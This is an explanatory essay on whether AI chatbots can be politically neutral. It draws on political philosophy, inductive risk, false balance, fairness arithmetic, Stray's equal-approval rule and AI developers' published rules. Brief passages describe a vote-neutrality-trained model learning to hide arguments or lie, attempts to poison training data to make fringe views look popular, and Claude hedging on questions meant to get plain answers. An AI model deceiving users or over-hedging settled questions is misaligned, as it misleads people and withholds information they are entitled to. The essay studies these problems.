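A developer who removes one slant from a model has to put something in its place. When Google stopped Gemini from copying the proportions in its image data, it had to choose other proportions. Critics of neutral AI think the same is true of every rule for answering political questions, however fair it sounds. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who writes such a rule has to decide which topics to treat as political, which positions to count as sides, and who has to prove what.
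2. Facts alone cannot settle those decisions, which depend on judgements about what matters.
3. So a developer who chooses a neutral rule is making a value choice.

Where to place the burden of proof is the least obvious of these decisions. Suppose a user asks whether a new food additive is safe, and the few studies so far have found no harm. If critics have to prove harm, the model should answer that the additive is probably safe, but if the manufacturer has to prove safety, the model should answer that nobody knows yet. Both answers fit the studies, and further studies would not settle who should bear the burden of proof.

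The legal scholar Michael Perry argued that "there is no neutral justification for neutral political justification" (quoted in Iwasa, 2010, *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*), because any defence of neutral politics will appeal to something that supporters of, say, a religious state reject. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to language models in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They note that neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility, and that a moderate answer halfway between left and right is also a political position.

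The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a neutral answer is as partisan as any other, which people often add as a fourth step. That would follow only if every value choice favoured a political side to the same extent. Answering politely, for example, expresses a value without favouring a political side.

### What Rawls thought a state could achieve

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls asked how a government could be fair to citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality, and he distinguished three standards of neutrality.

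Neutrality of procedure means justifying rules without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to values such as impartiality and consistency. Rawls did not claim that his own theory was neutral in this way, which rests on the moral idea that citizens are free and equal. Neutrality of aim means that the state does nothing intended to favour one outlook over another. Rawls thought a just state could achieve this, at least on constitutional questions and basic matters of justice. Neutrality of effect means that the state's actions do not help some outlooks gain followers at the expense of others, and he thought this was impossible.

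His reason was that any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier than others. A religion that can survive only by controlling the government and punishing dissenters will shrink in a country where people are free to leave it. Rawls would also let sects live apart from the modern world, but their children would have to learn their rights as citizens, including that leaving the religion is not a crime. Some children will probably leave once they know that they can, though the lesson isn't meant to draw them away. The state could prevent these departures only by keeping children ignorant of their rights. Rawls regretted some of these losses but didn't regard them as injustices in themselves.

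A developer who wanted neutrality of effect would face a similar choice. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) describes how a developer could train a model to have no effect on users' votes, by measuring their voting intentions before and after conversations and penalising any change. Such a model would learn to stop people from changing their minds, by hiding good arguments or even lying. Stray cites an experiment where conversations with language models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. In his view, that shift alone does not prove bias, because it matters whether good arguments or manipulation caused it.

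Neutrality of aim, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. The chatbots in NewsGuard's audit cited left-leaning pink slime sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, possibly without anyone intending it. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten imagines a government that makes the majority's religion official only because it expects this to make the state more stable. The government has no opinion on whether the religion is true and no wish to spread it, yet hardly anyone would call the policy neutral.

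Patten therefore proposes a fourth standard, neutrality of treatment, which compares the help each side gets. In his example, a town lets any group book a public field for a team sport. Many residents want to play softball and very few want to play cricket, so the softball players benefit far more, and the cricketers may never raise a team. The town is still neutral by this standard because it gives both groups the same right to the field. A neutral chatbot would likewise apply the same standards of evidence and the same tone to comparable requests from each side, even if one side then persuaded more users. The standard needs a measure of help that is separate from results. This is harder to find for a chatbot than for a field, where the town can count hours, because a chatbot could write equally long paragraphs for both sides but give one side's best argument and the other's worst.

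### Neutrality by degrees

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz was more sceptical of neutrality than Rawls, but he gave a useful reply to people who treat it as all or nothing. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he defined a neutral party as someone who could affect two sides' fortunes and who helps or hinders them equally, because doing so has an equal effect. Help can be more or less equal, so neutrality "can be a matter of degree", a phrase Fisher and colleagues quote. Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, people can still object to large departures from it, just as customers who accept that no butcher's scale is perfectly accurate would object to one that added 200 grams to every order.

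Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality, which seems to contradict this. The two claims may be compatible, because a degree of neutrality makes sense only when people agree on what the contest is and where to start measuring. Raz's example was a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, in which Uruguay had no dealings with either country. If Uruguay could sell both a useful commodity that only one of them lacks, neutrality in the ordinary sense would mean not starting to sell it once the war has begun. But if withholding help counts as hindering, staying out hinders the country with the shortage. Raz thought the problem was worst when a state tries to be neutral between whole ways of life, because everything it does affects them. A question about a single ballot measure is a much narrower contest, so people are more likely to agree on a starting point.

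Iwasa also argues from arithmetic. If one person wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, the state can supply 1, which is 5 away from each. If a third person wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three. The state could get closer to equality by supplying 1,000 units, since the distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999, but nobody wants 1,000. Iwasa concludes that political neutrality is almost impossible. The example could equally show that equal distance is a bad definition of neutrality, since an amount can be equally far from what everyone wants without being fair.

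### How much evidence is enough

Values are involved even when a model states only facts, according to the argument from inductive risk. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, he argued, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

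A little algebra makes this precise. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the cost of stating it if it is false, and S the cost of staying silent if it is true. Stating the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and silence has an expected cost of p × S. Stating it is therefore better when

p > F/(F + S)

How confident someone should be before making a claim depends on how bad they think it is to say something false compared with staying silent about something true. If the two mistakes are equally bad, anything above 50% is enough. If a false statement is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95%. Two editors who both think there is a 90% chance that a candidate took a bribe can therefore disagree about whether to publish only because their values differ. The editor who thinks the two mistakes are equally serious publishes, while the one who thinks a false accusation is 19 times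 as bad waits.

Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that value choices arise well before anyone announces a conclusion. One of her examples was research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Someone worried mainly about public health has a reason to count a borderline slide as a tumour, while someone worried mainly about needless regulation has a reason not to. Any published tumour rate that a language model uses already depends on how people made those decisions.

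Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not for vaccinating children, so no single threshold suits everyone who might use the result.

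Rudner had already answered this kind of argument in 1953. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, and so must have judged the evidence for that figure strong enough. Followers of Jeffrey can respond that being 80% confident is different from accepting a further claim about that confidence. Even if they are right, someone who publishes a figure for other people to use has decided that it is ready to publish.

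A language model can follow Jeffrey's advice only in part. If it gives the chance of a side effect as 1 in 10,000, a cautious user and a bold one can each apply their own threshold. But the model can't attach a probability to every study, definition and background fact behind that figure, so it has to take most of them for granted.

Inductive risk also leaves less room for politics than people sometimes suppose. Douglas argued in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not replace evidence. By the formula above, a claim that is 99.9% likely to be true is worth stating unless a false statement would be at least 999 times as bad as silence. Thresholds therefore matter mostly for uncertain claims. A developer can also use the same threshold whichever party a claim would embarrass. A model that reports one party's scandals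 at 60% certainty but the other's only at 95% is biased, even though no threshold is free of values.

### The comparison with a judge

The best way to defend neutrality is to admit that it is a value. Patten calls it a "downstream" value, meaning that people adopt it because of other things they care about. If the United States stayed neutral between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden, it would still be neutral between those two countries.

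A judge's impartiality is a value, and a ruler who wanted the courts to favour his friends would reject it. Suppose an impartial judge orders a landlord to return a tenant's deposit. Her belief in impartiality would have led her to rule against the tenant if the evidence had favoured the landlord, so that belief did not decide the case. Even if Perry is right that nobody has a neutral argument for impartial courts, it does not follow that each ruling is partisan. Likewise, some people may reject a developer's reasons for choosing even-handedness, but that does not make every answer political.

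Patten supports neutrality because people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions. If a town taxes everyone to build a lacrosse stadium and does nothing comparable for other interests, residents who don't care for lacrosse have less money for what they do care about. This reason applies less clearly to AI companies. Patten says governments have a duty of fairness that does not apply in the same way to private individuals, and a company is a private body whose customers can leave. Like a newspaper with a party line, a firm that openly sold a socialist or Catholic chatbot would wrong nobody. The case for neutrality is stronger when a few companies supply most people's information, because leaving is then harder and the companies' influence is more like a government's.

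The comparison with a judge is also limited because judges apply laws that other people wrote, and those laws may be unjust. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials to send people who had escaped from slavery back to their owners. A judge who treated every claimant alike under that law could still have done terrible things. Impartiality is a defence against the charge that a particular ruling favours one side, but the rules themselves need a separate defence.

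### When accuracy and balance pull apart

Gemini's vague answer about whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm was a case of false balance, but the standard example comes from journalism. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it, though climate scientists were far from evenly divided.

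Quoting one expert from each side can mislead readers about how much experts agree, even when readers also see the true numbers. Derek Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people how many experts had taken each side of an issue. When he added a comment from one expert on each side, people became worse at telling apart issues on which the experts largely agreed and issues on which they were divided.

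Accuracy should therefore come before balance on a question that the evidence answers. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, an even-handed essay would leave them worse informed than a plain no. But accuracy is not enough, because, as Stray points out, people can deceive with true facts alone. A chatbot that described every crime committed by immigrants and none committed by anyone else could get each detail right and still mislead its users about immigration. A model therefore needs balance in the facts it chooses as well as in the opinions it presents.

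Sometimes even an honest and careful system can't be even-handed in every sense at once. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, compare political neutrality with fairness in statistical prediction, where several reasonable definitions of fairness usually conflict. They cite a formula by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, which also applies to a model that checks politicians' claims:

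false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of a party's claims that are false, v is the share of the model's "false" labels that are correct, and m is the share of false claims that the model misses. The false alarm rate is the share of a party's true claims that the model labels false.

Suppose parties A and B each make 1,000 claims, and 200 of A's and 400 of B's are false. The model treats the parties alike in two respects. It catches 80% of each party's false claims, and 80% of its labels are correct for each party.

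| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 200 | 400 |
| False claims that the model catches | 160 | 320 |
| True claims | 800 | 600 |
| True claims that the model wrongly labels false | 40 | 80 |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 13.3% |

Party B can fairly complain that its politicians' true statements are more than twice as likely as the other party's to be labelled false. The developer can fairly reply that the labels are equally reliable for both parties. To equalise the false alarms, the developer would have to make the labels less reliable for one party than for the other, or miss more of one party's falsehoods. Both sides understand the arithmetic, but they want different kinds of equality.

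Dai and Xiao recommend considering several conflicting measures rather than choosing one as correct. They also cite research on 18 real datasets in which many models nearly satisfied several definitions of fairness once the researchers allowed small differences. This fits Raz's point about degrees. But the remaining differences will be larger when one party makes many more false claims than the other.

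### Positions that few people would balance

Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to present slavery as a question with two respectable sides, but many American politicians treated it that way in 1858. Stephen Douglas, defending his Senate seat against Abraham Lincoln, argued that the nation should take no position on slavery and let the people of each territory decide. He said he did not care whether they voted it "up or down". Lincoln replied that only someone who saw nothing wrong in slavery could say this, because no one can logically say he doesn't care whether a wrong is voted up or down.

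Sandel (1994), in a review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, disputes Rawls's view that citizens should set their moral and religious doctrines aside when they settle basic political questions. He argues that whether this is reasonable depends partly on which doctrine is true, and he applies this to abortion. If the Catholic Church is right that a human life in the full moral sense begins at conception, a law that leaves the decision to each woman is not neutral about the Church's view, because it assumes that the view is mistaken. Sandel thinks supporters of abortion rights have to make the moral argument for them, and that they can win it.

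A follower of Rawls can say that slavery is incompatible with free and equal citizenship, so opposing it requires no particular religion or moral philosophy. Sandel grants that this works today, because the Civil War and the civil rights movement made equal citizenship part of American political culture. But in 1858 the Constitution still accommodated slavery, and the Supreme Court had recently ruled that African Americans were not citizens. A theory based on the shared ideas of that time would have had trouble explaining why Lincoln was right about slavery, and so would a language model trained on the newspapers of 1858 and told to balance whatever the public disputed.

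Patten's version of neutrality handles slavery better because the state is neutral for a moral reason, which is to give everyone a fair chance to live by their own convictions. A slaveholder who asks for neutral treatment is demanding that chance for himself while denying it to the people he enslaves, so the state owes his position no neutrality. A developer who accepts this reasoning can have a model answer plainly that slavery was wrong. The model can still give a history student an accurate account of what slavery's defenders argued, since describing an argument isn't endorsing it.

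The test works less well when people disagree about who is entitled to that fair chance. Much of the dispute over abortion is about whether the fetus counts. A chatbot that gives each side equal space treats that question as open, which the most committed people on both sides deny. Equal space may still be the best available policy, but the reason for it has to be something like respect for users who are making up their own minds.

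Letting developers place some positions beyond debate is also risky, because activists will want to add their opponents' views to the list. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the list short and publishing the reasons for each entry, but someone would still have to judge each case.

### One question under four rules

These standards conflict in practice. Suppose a city is about to vote on limiting annual rent increases, and a resident asks a chatbot, "Should we cap rents?" The developer could have the model decline to answer, give each side equal space, or weight the sides by expert agreement or public opinion.

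Economists largely agree on one part of the question. In 2012 the University of Chicago asked a panel of prominent economists whether they agreed that limits on rent increases in cities such as New York and San Francisco had improved the amount and quality of affordable rental housing. About 81% disagreed and 2% agreed. Suppose that 60% of this city's residents support the cap and 40% oppose it. Leaving out the economists who were unsure or had no opinion, a model that divides 400 words strictly by each rule would allocate them as follows.

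| Rule | Words for the cap | Words against it | What the rule treats equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | 0 | 0 | The two campaigns |
| Equal space | 200 | 200 | The two positions |
| Weight by expert agreement | 10 | 390 | Each economist with a view |
| Weight by public opinion | 240 | 160 | Each resident |

A model that declines to help either campaign treats them equally, but its refusal still favours whichever one can reach voters without it, probably the one with more money. Iwasa repeats an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore about a father whose two children are quarrelling. If he refuses to intervene, the older and stronger child will win, and the younger one may not see that as neutral. The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski would judge the refusal by what help each side could reasonably have expected. People could expect help from a chatbot that explained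 every other measure on the ballot, but not from one that has never discussed ballot measures. Iwasa objects that reasonable people can expect different things. Fisher and colleagues point out that refusal can also keep useful facts from people who need them. A tenant, for example, may want to know what protection the law already provides.

Giving two positions equal space avoids judging which is stronger. But on whether rent caps improve the supply of affordable housing, it creates false balance, because the economists on the panel were far from evenly split. The rule also assumes that there are only two sides. Residents who would rather have the city build public housing, or give poor tenants money towards their rent, get no space unless the developer counts them as a third and fourth side, and each added side reduces the space for the others.

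Weighting by expert agreement is neutral in the sense that it follows the evidence whichever campaign that helps. But the economists answered a question about the amount and quality of housing, and the resident asked what the city should do. Research by Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian (2019) found that when San Francisco extended rent control to more buildings, tenants in those buildings became more likely to stay in their homes. Their landlords also cut the supply of rental housing by 15%, which probably raised rents for everyone else. Economists can estimate both effects, but their training gives them no special authority to decide whether protecting current tenants justifies higher rents for future ones. If the model gives the cap's supporters 10 words, it settles that question in favour of people who care mainly about supply.

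Weighting by public opinion treats residents equally and gives experts no special power. But it favours the majority, and it gives a resident who has misread the proposal as much weight as one who has studied it. It also leaves out people who would like to move to the city but can't afford to, even though the cap may raise the rents they would pay. And a user in the next town, where 70% oppose rent control, would get an answer about the same policy that leaned the other way. Under Douglas's plan for slavery, the answer also depended on which territory a person lived in.

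A developer could combine the rules instead. The model could describe the likely effects on supply and on existing tenants according to the strength of the evidence, then give equal space to both sides of whether a city should put its present tenants ahead of its future ones. This would avoid false balance on the economics without letting economists settle the political question. The developer would still have to decide which questions count as economic, and a campaigner who thinks economists are wrong about the effect on supply will object to that decision.

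## Practical ways to come closer to neutrality

Users will ask a chatbot about rent caps even if philosophers never agree on what neutrality means, so its developer has to choose some way of answering. Fisher and colleagues set out the options in a 2025 machine-learning conference paper. They think perfect neutrality is out of reach for practical as well as philosophical reasons. Nobody can fully check whether an AI is neutral, because judging its effects would require predicting how its answers change a country's politics, and judging its aims would require knowing what its developers intended. Even if engineers could remove every slant that comes from documents and raters, individual answers could still be slanted because a language model picks its words partly at random. If it praises a senator in 100 of 1,000 conversations and attacks her in another 100, it may be fair on average, but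 a voter who asks once may get the attack.

Fisher and colleagues also doubt that everyone wants neutrality. People often prefer models that share their opinions, and American companies have free-speech rights that may cover a chatbot with a point of view. If one side of a dispute has worse sources, a model that always represents both sides may repeat misinformation. The researchers still want developers to try to make models more neutral, because biased models can influence what people believe and how they vote.

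### Eight techniques and their costs

They propose eight techniques and judge each by whether it keeps answers useful, safe, clear and fair, and whether it leaves users in control of what they read. None does well on all five counts. The examples below suppose a user has asked whether a city should cap rents.

| Technique | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model says it does not discuss ballot measures | Users may go without facts they need |
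| Avoidance | The model explains what a rent cap is and stops there | The user gets no answer and may not see why |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out every reasonable position | Long answers, and a risk of false balance |
| Transparency in the answer | The model supports the cap and adds that its answer leans left | The slant is still there |
| Uniform neutrality | Tenants and landlords get the same answer | The answer ignores the user's situation |
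| Reflective neutrality | The model supports the cap for users who support it and opposes it for users who don't | Users hear their own views repeated |
| Transparency in the system | The developer publishes tests showing that the model usually supports rent caps | The slant is still there |
| Diversity across models | A tenants' union and a landlords' association each offer a chatbot | Contradictory answers, and some unsafe systems |

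Refusal is at least hard to misunderstand. In 2024, Google had Gemini decline questions about elections and refer users to its search engine. But a model that refuses one party's requests more often than the other's is biased, even if each refusal looks cautious. Avoidance gives users a little more information, which can mislead them. Fisher and colleagues imagine someone asking what share of a budget should go to schools. If the model replies that schools currently get 30%, it has only stated a fact, but the reader may take it as a recommendation.

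Reasonable pluralism is probably what most people mean by a balanced answer. The term comes from Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague. A developer has to be more specific and decide, for instance, whether abolishing private landlords is a reasonable position on rent. Each position included also makes an answer longer, and a reader who stops after two paragraphs will have read only the first positions.

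The two kinds of transparency involve accepting the slant and telling people about it. For whole systems, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "Political Nutrition Label", modelled on food labels. It would show a model's leanings on separate scales, such as economic and social questions, along with its training data and the make-up of the teams that rated and tested it. Different countries would need different labels. Unlike a food label, which lists measured amounts, a political label would require somebody to decide where the zero on each scale goes. Fisher and colleagues leave open whether governments, companies or users should make such decisions. They also cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when they knew about the bias, so a label may do less good than its supporters hope.

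Uniform and reflective neutrality are direct opposites. Under uniform neutrality, a model should give about the same answer whatever information it has about the user, so people in liberal and conservative states who ask where to register to vote should get equally helpful replies. It should also treat comparable subjects, such as Trump and Obama, alike. A perfectly uniform model could still be slanted, for example if it recommended rent caps to everybody.

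Under reflective neutrality, the model mirrors each user's leanings, much as a therapist repeats a patient's thought without judging it. Something like this already happens by accident. Stray cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which language models gave different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, a territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought over. Each user may like the answer they get, but the two now agree less about the facts. Cen, a researcher on an MIT study of chatbots' election answers, advised developers against personalising political answers, according to Fortune (2025). She thought that starting with a fairly generic answer and letting the user's follow-up questions add depth could be better.

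A developer can use different techniques for different questions. One is to write a decision tree, which outsiders can inspect. It works for "Where can I vote?", but Fisher and colleagues admit that it works poorly for "Is climate change caused by human activity?", because people disagree about whether that is a political question. Another is to let users choose the responses they prefer and train the model on their choices. This adapts to unforeseen cases but tends to favour the majority.

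Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1 used. They decided in advance that questions about voting and universal human rights should get plain answers, harmful requests should get refusals, and contested political questions should get several viewpoints. GPT-4o came closest to this standard, giving several viewpoints on 99.3% of the political opinion questions and refusing every harmful request. Claude was the most cautious. On questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it gave several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time. Llama answered 30% of the harmful requests and R1 answered 83%.

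GPT-4o also did the labelling, which is a reason for caution about its first place. A human check of a small sample found only 75% agreement. All four models are now well out of date. The Claude result is still a useful warning that a model that has learned to give both sides may do so even when its developers don't want it to. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the framework, calls for research on which of the techniques users value.

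### Maximum equal approval

Stray's proposal makes users' opinions the standard itself. For a controversial question, the developer surveys people on each side about several draft answers. The survey does not ask whether a draft is the text they want, but whether it fairly represents their view, among others. If s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the two sides who say yes, the developer should choose the draft with the highest a for which

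s₁ = s₂ = a

Stray calls this maximum equal approval. Suppose a developer has three drafts about the rent cap. The first argues for the cap and mentions the objections at the end, and 80% of the cap's supporters but only 40% of its opponents approve of it. The second gives both cases in full, and 55% of each side approve. The third is so vague that it says almost nothing, and 30% of each side approve. The second draft wins because it has the higher approval of the two drafts that both sides approve of equally.

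A developer who chose the draft that pleases the most people would instead pick the one that argues for the cap. If the two sides are equally large, that draft pleases 60% of people and the draft with both cases pleases 55%. If 70% of the raters support the cap, the first draft pleases 68% and the second still pleases 55%. Ordinary training on ratings therefore favours the larger group, while Stray's rule gives each side the same weight whatever its size.

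The idea comes from Wikipedia, whose neutrality policy is that editors should describe a dispute so that all the major participants accept the description of their own views. Stray thinks the people who hold these views deserve equal respect, though he does not claim that the views are equally good. He compares the AI's role to that of a mediator who is on everybody's side. He accepts that on the most bitter questions, such as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, the best available answer might win only 20% approval from each side. Unlike a model trained never to change anyone's vote, a model that followed his rule could persuade people, as long as both sides thought it had presented the arguments fairly.

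Requiring equal approval from both sides can rule out a draft that both sides like better. Suppose one draft about rents is approved by 55% of supporters and 55% of opponents, and a new draft by 70% of supporters and 60% of opponents. The strict rule rejects the new draft because 70 and 60 are not equal. To avoid this, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the developer first discard every draft that could be replaced by another with more approval from one side and no less from the other. From the remaining drafts, called the Pareto frontier, the developer then picks the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides, which here is the new draft.

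### A test with 7,434 people

Stray and colleagues tested this on 20 American disputes, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the ordinary answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. For the other three, they told GPT to argue for one side, to argue for the other, or to give each side a short paragraph and end by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

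The scores below show average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", where 0 means strong disagreement, 0.5 means no opinion either way and 0.75 means agreement.

| Answer | Score from the more conservative side | Score from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT giving both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |
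| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The two-sided answer won under the rule on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type of answer won more than three. Equal length did not guarantee this, since one side might have trusted AI less or thought that GPT had chosen weak arguments for its position. Grok's ordinary answers pleased the two sides almost equally but were on the Pareto frontier for only one issue. Like the vague draft about rents, they were even-handed but not much liked.

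On average, two-sided answers scored only about 0.06 lower than answers that took the reader's side. The drop was much larger on some issues, at 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to the other side appearing at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Answers to angry or loaded questions also scored lower than answers to neutral ones.

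Stray's original question was about fair representation, but the main results measure approval. The researchers also asked whether each answer was fair, and participants rated an answer that took their own side at most 2% fairer, on average, than the two-sided one. That could mean that a balanced answer loses almost nothing in perceived fairness. But it also means that people called a one-sided answer fair when it was on their side, so their ratings are a poor guide to what an impartial judge would call fair. Requiring approval from both sides partly corrects for this, because the two sides are biased in opposite directions.

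### Objections to the rule

Someone has to decide who the sides are. Stray and colleagues chose one standard survey question for each issue and divided people by their answers, so a person who would allow abortion only in the first weeks of pregnancy was still put in one of two groups. They had good reason not to use party loyalty instead, because opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether people were liberal or conservative. But they selected 20 questions by hand, and a chatbot with millions of users would need software to identify the sides of disputes that no pollster has studied. Stray also warns that someone could make a fringe opinion look popular by planting text in the training data, as the Pravda network's operators apparently tried to do.

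The method is harder to apply with more than two sides. Suppose a third group in the city wants public housing instead of a rent cap, and only 10% of them approve of the draft that gives both cases. A longer draft that covers all three positions gets 30% approval from each group. If the developer counts the third group as a side, the longer draft wins, although the two original groups like it much less. If the developer doesn't, the third group has no say. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. Stray and colleagues mention that a developer could aim for approval in proportion to each group's size, but that would weaken the protection for minorities that makes the rule attractive.

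Raters could also cheat. Suppose one of the three drafts now favours the cap, one opposes it and one gives both cases.

| Draft | Supporters' approval | Opponents' honest approval | Opponents' tactical approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the cap | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Gives both cases | 55% | 55% | 20% |
| Opposes the cap | 45% | 75% | 45% |

If everyone is honest, the draft with both cases wins. If enough opponents of the cap pretend to dislike it and hide their enthusiasm for the draft that opposes the cap, that draft appears to have equal approval of 45% and wins instead. Participants in the 2026 study had no obvious reason to do this, since their answers would not determine what any chatbot said, but campaigners would have a strong reason once a company trained its models this way. A company could make the tactic harder by choosing raters at random and keeping their names secret, as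 courts do with some juries.

The most serious objection is that approval is not evidence of truth. Suppose a user asks whether crime in the city has risen. A draft that gives the correct figures gets 75% approval from one side and 35% from the other, while a draft that says the picture is mixed gets 50% from each, so the vaguer draft would be chosen. Stray replies that people who care about accuracy will not approve an answer that leaves out good evidence. That helps when at least one side knows the facts, but not when both sides believe the same falsehood. In the crime example, the side that prefers the vague draft also has no reason to object to it. Stray and colleagues have not yet tested his reply, because their study covered only disputes about values. It asked about carbon taxes, for example, but not about whether the climate is changing. A developer could avoid the problem by first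 checking the drafts against the evidence and then comparing only the accurate ones.

Under OpenAI's rules, the facts in an answer should not depend on what the user already believes. Stray is less strict. He thinks an AI need not mention flat-earth theories to most people, but should include the best arguments for a flat earth when the user believes in one, in the hope that the user will find the arguments for a round earth more convincing.

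### The developers' own rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document about how its models should behave, says that a model should never steer users towards an agenda of its own. On a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should normally describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. On slavery or genocide, it should say plainly that they are wrong. It should also argue for any point on the spectrum of opinion when asked. OpenAI's examples include a case for Stalin as a good leader, which the model should write while noting that his government caused millions of deaths.

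OpenAI also does not treat refusal as neutral, because declining to discuss a polarising subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". One of its examples is a question about Tiananmen Square, the subject that Fridman said Gemini would not discuss. Where there are several views, the model should give each one attention according to how widely people accept it and how good the evidence for it is. These two standards can conflict, as public and expert opinion did in the example of the city voting on rents.

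Anthropic also addresses neutrality in Claude's constitution, the document of values that it uses in training. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) dates the document to January 2026 and describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. Anthropic wants Claude to be rightly seen as fair by people across the political spectrum. Like most professionals who deal with the public, Claude should generally avoid volunteering political opinions. It should make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, and try to represent several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

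Anthropic's test of consensus differs from OpenAI's approach of naming violations of fundamental rights. That test applies to new disputes without anyone having to update a list, but it depends on what people happen to agree on. Americans had no moral consensus on slavery in 1858, for example. OpenAI's approach would give the right answer even then, but it relies on the company to recognise which rights are fundamental. A University of Oxford comment (2026) notes that Anthropic's constitution never uses the term "human rights", although the 2023 version referred to the UN's declaration. Many of the constitution's values, such as privacy and equal treatment, still overlap with human rights.

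Both companies admit that their rules rest on values. OpenAI warns that its models may stay neutral on matters that some people find morally offensive. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that what counts as helpful and safe results from "inherently value-laden decision-making", and that more intelligence will not settle such questions. Anthropic writes, in a passage about ethics in general, that its intention "is not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". Where full neutrality is impossible or undesirable, it aims for judgements that a wide range of people can feel reasonably comfortable with. This resembles Stray's rule but does not require equal approval.

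Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits that the company rewards in training. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. This standard concerns how Claude appears, so a model could meet it and still leave out one side's best evidence. Anthropic has other rules against such omissions. In the same publication, it acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. By April 2026, Anthropic was working with three outside organisations to review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations, according to its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

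Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires neutrality everywhere. OpenAI lets a business that builds on its models instruct them to argue against affirmative action, and acknowledges that the business's customers may not know about the instruction. It promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own ChatGPT. Anthropic also lets business customers change Claude's political defaults. A model can therefore be partisan in another company's app even if it is even-handed in its developer's own.

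According to Google's overview of the Gemini app, Gemini should give several perspectives by default on subjective topics. After the trouble with Gemini's historical pictures in 2024, Sundar Pichai told staff that Google had always sought to give users unbiased information. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left because of the text available on the internet. Its goal was to remove bias and have Llama explain both sides of contentious issues. Both companies described bias as a departure from a neutral standard, and neither mentioned the choices involved in setting that standard.

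xAI's prompt for Grok 4 told the model to look for sources representing all parties, an instruction that could have come from any of the other companies. But the line about media bias singles out one kind of source for distrust, which is a judgement about who is reliable. Musk himself has since named values that he wants people to instil in AI.

These are all statements of intention. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic says that its instructions to Claude are not foolproof.

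### Many models with different leanings

LeCun would rather have many models with different leanings, like a democracy's newspapers, than rely on any company's rules. Fisher and colleagues call this neutrality through diversity and trace it to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1919 that ideas should compete as goods do in a market. The great advantage of this approach is that nobody has to define neutrality. Left-wing users, right-wing users and those who want to compare views can all find models that suit them. But users would need to know which way each model leans, and Fisher and colleagues write that companies seldom tell them.

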